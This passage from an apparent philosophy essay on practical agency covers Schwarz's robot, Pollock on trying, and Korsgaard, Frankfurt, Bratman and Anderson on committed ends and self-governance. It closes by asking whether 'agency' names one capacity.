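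Schwarz thinks this picture of infallible, uncaused acts looks "crazy", but also thinks a well-designed robot would represent its own choices this way. Suppose a signal down a red wire usually raises the robot's left arm, but presses the arm against a wall if one is in the way. "Raise the left arm" then describes the option poorly, because the robot may not know whether a wall is there. It is better to give the robot a basic command, X₂, and let it learn by trial and error what usually follows.

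The robot can assume that X₂ is available. It doesn't need a record of what would cause it to choose X₂, and such a record might make it do worse. It could then choose X₂ because it liked the past that the choice would imply. From the robot's point of view, its commands, or "willings", have effects but no causes. Schwarz calls them useful fictions because the robot actually contains only electrical signals with ordinary causes.

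Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, raises a related problem about acts that people choose but may fail to perform. Suppose someone offers you $10 to wiggle your left index finger in ten minutes, or $100 to wiggle your right one, which is paralysed and may not recover in time. The expected value of wiggling the right finger is $100 however unlikely you are to manage it, because the calculation assumes that you do. It is better to compare *trying* to wiggle each finger. If you are sure you can wiggle the left one, trying with the right is better only if its chance of success is above 10%.

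But people can't always try. If you have watched someone burn a wooden block to ash, nothing you did would count as trying to paint it red. You would be equally unable to try if the burning was a trick and the block was safe, as long as you believed it had burned. Pollock therefore proposes the following measure:

value of A = P(can try A) × [EV(trying A) − EV(doing nothing, given that one can try A)]

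Suppose you will receive $10 whatever you do. Act A would earn you another $10, but you have only a 50% chance of being able to try it. Act B would earn you another $1, and you will certainly be able to try it. Either act would succeed if you tried it. A is worth 0.5 × (20 − 10) = $5 and B is worth 1 × (11 − 10) = $1, so you should choose A. Pollock shows that comparing acts this way amounts to comparing policies of the form "try to do A if you can try to do A".

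Pollock and Schwarz disagree less than they seem to. Schwarz's robot is certain only about the commands it can issue now, whereas Pollock is concerned with decisions about later acts. In January, the writer can't be certain that she will even be able to try to visit the archive in June. Thin definitions therefore need an account of how an agent represents its options. But a fairly simple robot could satisfy that account without any view about which ends are worth pursuing.

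### What makes an end binding?

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks that agents need principles about ends too. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, a paper first published in 1997, argues that nobody can be required to take the means to her ends unless there are also ends she is required to have. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A person must be able to violate a genuine requirement.
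2. If the writer's end were simply whatever she wanted most at the time, then television would be her end whenever she chose it over working. Apart from mistakes about the facts, she could never fail to take the means to her end.
3. So having an end must involve more than wanting something most. It involves committing oneself to the end, and the commitment still applies when one would rather do something else.
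4. To stay committed despite distractions, the writer needs something to tell herself about why she is doing so, and it has to be better than "I wanted this yesterday".
5. So she must think she has reason to pursue the end, and there must be principles about which ends to adopt.

The argument up to step 3 is good, but it requires little beyond Bratman's view that intentions differ from desires. The writer can still intend to finish her book on an evening when she would rather watch television. Step 4 is much more doubtful, because people sometimes commit to ends they think worthless.

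Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, imagines resolving out of spite to burn all his roommate's books, without believing that this would be good in any way. Burning them all is still his goal, and he would fall short of it if he forgot the cookbooks in the kitchen. Korsgaard says that someone who chooses an end he doesn't consider good, a "heroic existentialist", must at least regard his own choice as creating a reason. Wallace disagrees, because he could burn the books without thinking that having resolved to do something so silly makes it worth doing.

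People can also be very clever in pursuing ends they disapprove of, such as putting off a difficult chapter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as an objection to Korsgaard. Someone can be instrumentally rational or irrational about an end that goes against her own judgement, so the requirement to take the means to an end can't depend on her endorsing it.

Wallace does accept that such intentions are a poor basis for long-term planning. If he thinks he ought to spend Saturday reading admissions files, he can hardly plan to watch a game instead, since he will be hoping not to carry out the plan. Boredom also threatens these intentions more than physical obstacles do. Someone who thinks he shouldn't buy a bottle of rum may still persist after finding one shop closed and another out of stock. But the book-burner will almost certainly stop if he becomes interested in a football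 match, because by then his anger will have faded.

This makes step 4 more plausible for a year of writing than for an afternoon of spite. The writer will be bored on many Sundays, and she will probably give up the book if she sees nothing good in it. But although seeing something good in an end helps people keep pursuing it, it doesn't follow that they must see something good in it to have it as an end.

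### Someone who always gives way

Korsgaard's second argument concerns a person who never resists distraction. If the writer stops work whenever she feels timid, lazy or depressed, she merely acts on her desire to finish the book at some times and on her desires to do other things at others. Korsgaard concludes that such a person never really wills an end and, considered as an agent, doesn't exist.

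As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this gives the writer a reason not to always give in, but no reason to resist on any particular evening. One lapse in an otherwise productive year wouldn't threaten her agency. Tenenbaum's baker similarly has to go back to her cake often enough, but not at any particular moment.

Korsgaard's book *Self-Constitution* (2009) suggests a reply. A house that lets in the rain is still a house, but each leak makes it a worse one, because sheltering people is part of what a house is for. On Korsgaard's view, to act is to make oneself the cause of an end. This requires effective means and behaviour that comes from the person herself, not merely from forces within her. Each lapse would then be a defect in the writer's action, even if she remained an agent.

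The reply deals with occasional lapses, but the writer could still ask why she should meet this standard. In 2006 the philosopher David Enoch imagined someone content to be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but doesn't aim to constitute itself in Korsgaard's way. Korsgaard's defenders answer that only an agent can even ask for a reason. That may show that the shmagent can't opt out of agency while she argues about it, but not that she has to accept Korsgaard's account of what agency involves.

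Part of the argument's appeal may come from a dislike of idleness. O'Connor argues in *Idleness, Usefulness and Self-Constitution* that philosophical accounts of self-constitution, including Korsgaard's and Harry Frankfurt's, rely on assumptions about the value of being useful. A retired man who walks, naps and reads as the mood takes him has no project that organizes his day, but it would be strange to say that no agent chose the walk.

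### Caring which desire wins

Frankfurt's account begins with people who care which of their desires they act on. In a 1971 essay, he described two drug addicts who both want the drug and also want to refrain from taking it. One wants to act on his desire to refrain, and when he takes the drug, he feels that a force other than his own will has moved him. The other, whom Frankfurt called a *wanton*, doesn't care which desire he acts on.

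Frankfurt's wanton lacks second-order volitions, which are wishes for a particular desire to move one to act. Not every desire about a desire is a second-order volition. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand her patients better, without wanting the craving to make her take it. Frankfurt thought that having second-order volitions was essential to being a person.

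A wanton, who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on, can still be excellent at means-end reasoning. If he is an addict, he can find the cheapest dealer, plan his route and weigh the risk of arrest. His preferences could satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory. Frankfurt didn't deny that the wanton acts, so the example doesn't refute a thin definition of agency. But most people do care which desires they act on, and a thin definition leaves that out.

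Gary Watson asked in 1975 why a desire about desires should have any special authority. If the first addict has conflicting desires about which of his desires should win, he seems to need a third-order desire to settle the conflict, and so on. He could also have a second-order desire that means nothing to him, such as one he absorbed from a disapproving father. Frankfurt later appealed to wholeheartedness, the absence of real conflict about which desire one stands behind. That stops the regress, but someone might be free of conflict only because he has never thought about his desires.

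Bratman looked for the authority in plans instead. He described *self-governing policies*, which are general intentions about which desires to treat as providing reasons in deliberation. Suppose the writer dislikes a rival historian and has a policy of giving her own spite no weight when deciding what to put in the book. She may still feel spiteful, but on Bratman's account the policy represents her standpoint because it helps to organise her thought and conduct over time and doesn't conflict with her other self-governing policies.

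Bratman's account improves on a bare second-order desire because it explains how the attitude works and why it persists. It explains how someone can govern her own life, but not whether she governs it well. She can still get a policy from a disapproving father, and a fanatic's policies may fit together better than anyone else's.

### Could higher-order preferences do the same work?

A decision theorist can represent preferences about preferences. In 1974 Richard Jeffrey discussed a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference. If hypnosis could change what he wants, his higher-order preference might lead him to pay for it. If he cannot change his preference, the higher-order one may make no difference to what he does.

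It can make a difference if acting on an unwanted desire itself lowers an option's value. Suppose the writer is deciding whether to include a cruel paragraph about her rival. Including it has a value of 5 because of her spite, and cutting it has a value of 3 because of her other concerns. Since the writer hates to be moved by spite, a decision theorist could subtract 4 from the value of including it. The table compares this approach with Bratman's kind of policy, first when her spite is mild and then when a bad review has made it stronger.

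| Strength of spite | No higher-order attitude | Acting on spite costs 4 | Policy of giving spite no weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Include it (5 against 3) | Cut it (3 against 1) | Cut it (3 against 0) |
| 9 | Include it (9 against 3) | Include it (5 against 3) | Cut it (3 against 0) |

A higher-order preference with a fixed strength competes with the writer's spite and can lose to it, whereas her policy removes the spite from the comparison. A decision theorist can reproduce this effect by giving acts of spite a penalty that always cancels out the spite. The model will then predict the writer's choices perfectly, but the theorist had to know about the policy to set the penalty. The model is therefore adequate for prediction, but an explanation of how the writer governs herself has to refer to the policy.

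### Acting for someone's sake

Other actions are hard to describe as attempts to bring anything about. The writer promised her dead grandmother to leave one story out of the book, and she keeps the promise out of love and respect. Weber would have called this value-rational. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argues that such cases are central to practical reason. She holds that people value things and other people in many ways, such as love, respect and admiration. On her view, an action is rational if it adequately expresses the attitudes the agent has good reason to hold.

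Anderson thinks results matter. A father who loves his sick son will try to get him effective treatment, and we would doubt his love if he didn't care whether it worked. But he adopts his son's recovery as a goal because he values the boy himself.

A maximiser can say that the writer prefers outcomes in which she keeps her promise, but she has to prefer that she herself keeps this particular promise. If she wanted people to keep as many promises as possible, she should break hers whenever this would lead two of her cousins to keep theirs, which she would consider a betrayal of her grandmother. If she wanted to keep as many of her own promises as possible, she should break this one whenever doing so would let her keep two others later.

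With outcomes described this finely, the maximiser can match the writer's choices, but the ranking no longer explains them. She decides to leave the story out by thinking about what she owes her grandmother, not by inferring it from how highly she ranks "promise kept by me", and the ranking only records her answer. Anderson's account has its own difficulty, since people disagree about what love and respect require, and it needs some way to tell a sincere but foolish gesture from an adequate one. But it starts from the considerations the writer would actually give.

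### Trying to win for the sake of the struggle

Games reverse the usual order of means and ends. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), distinguishes people who play in order to win from *striving players*, who take on the goal of winning because they want the struggle. In Twister, for example, much of the fun is in falling over, but only if the players are really trying to stay up. Someone may also refuse to read a strategy guide that would help him beat his wife at a board game, because it would spoil the contest.

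Suppose the writer plays chess with her sister on Friday nights. A maximiser can say that her real end is an enjoyable evening and that she adopts the goal of winning as a means to it. This is largely right. Schmidtz's retired teacher took up organ restoration in a similar way, although he kept his new end and she drops hers when the game ends.

The redescription becomes awkward once the game has started. Suppose the writer can checkmate her sister in one move, but could prolong an absorbing game by playing a weaker one. If she chose each move to maximise her enjoyment of the evening, she might play the weaker move, whereas a striving player would take the win. If she passed up the win, her sister would feel cheated, and the next game would be less absorbing because neither could trust the other to be trying.

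A defender of maximising can include the effect on future games, or can apply the standard to the writer's whole way of playing, as Russell and Subramanian apply it to an agent's program. The second answer is better, because the writer doesn't think about future Fridays when she sees the checkmate. But it means that a good maximiser must sometimes set her larger purpose aside and let a temporary goal guide her. She must also be ready to return to that purpose, so that she will abandon the game if the kitchen catches fire. An account of how well someone pursues a single fixed goal doesn't describe this skill in managing ends.

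### Does "agency" name one thing?

Most of these arguments concern what adult humans have besides skill at means-end reasoning. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, thinks that philosophers' habit of treating human intentional action as the standard case makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. She considers what minimal conditions simple behaviour must meet to count as agency, then turns to conscious and joint agency.

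The candidates for a minimal form vary enormously. In a set of agency concepts that Moss (2024), in *Concepts of Agency*, attributes to Samir Okasha, the least demanding requires only that the force behind an action be internal. Adlam and colleagues report a biologist's suggestion that even a traumatic memory could count as an agent, because it maintains itself while the person tries to suppress it. They also describe a well-known classification by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which includes these four types:

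| Type of agent | How it selects an action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex | Follows fixed rules about what it senses now | A thermostat |
| Model-based reflex | Also keeps track of the world | A robot vacuum that remembers where it has cleaned |
| Goal-based | Checks whether an action would achieve its goal | A robot taxi looking for a route that arrives on time |
| Utility-based | Compares how good the results would be | A robot taxi weighing time, cost and comfort |

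Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, argues that agency has a single essential property, the ability to model what would result from one's actions. This property usefully distinguishes the robot taxi from the thermostat, and it applies to animals and machines alike. But the wanton addict and the writer can both work out what would happen if they acted differently, so the property can't explain why only one of them cares which of her desires she acts on.

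The line may also exclude too much. In a 1978 essay, Frankfurt compared a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs a boy is moving with strings. Only the first spider is acting, even if spiders never model the results of their actions. This is consistent with Frankfurt's account of the wanton, because that account explains what it is to be a person, while the spider example is about action.

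It therefore seems better to treat agency as several capacities, some of which depend on others. A creature can guide its movements without comparing their results, and it can compare results without having policies about its own desires. But to have such policies, it needs some grasp of what acting on a desire would lead to. If a machine is an agent in Adlam and colleagues' sense, we can expect it to choose effective means, but we would need separate evidence to know whether it could keep a promise for someone's sake or stop playing when the kitchen caught fire.
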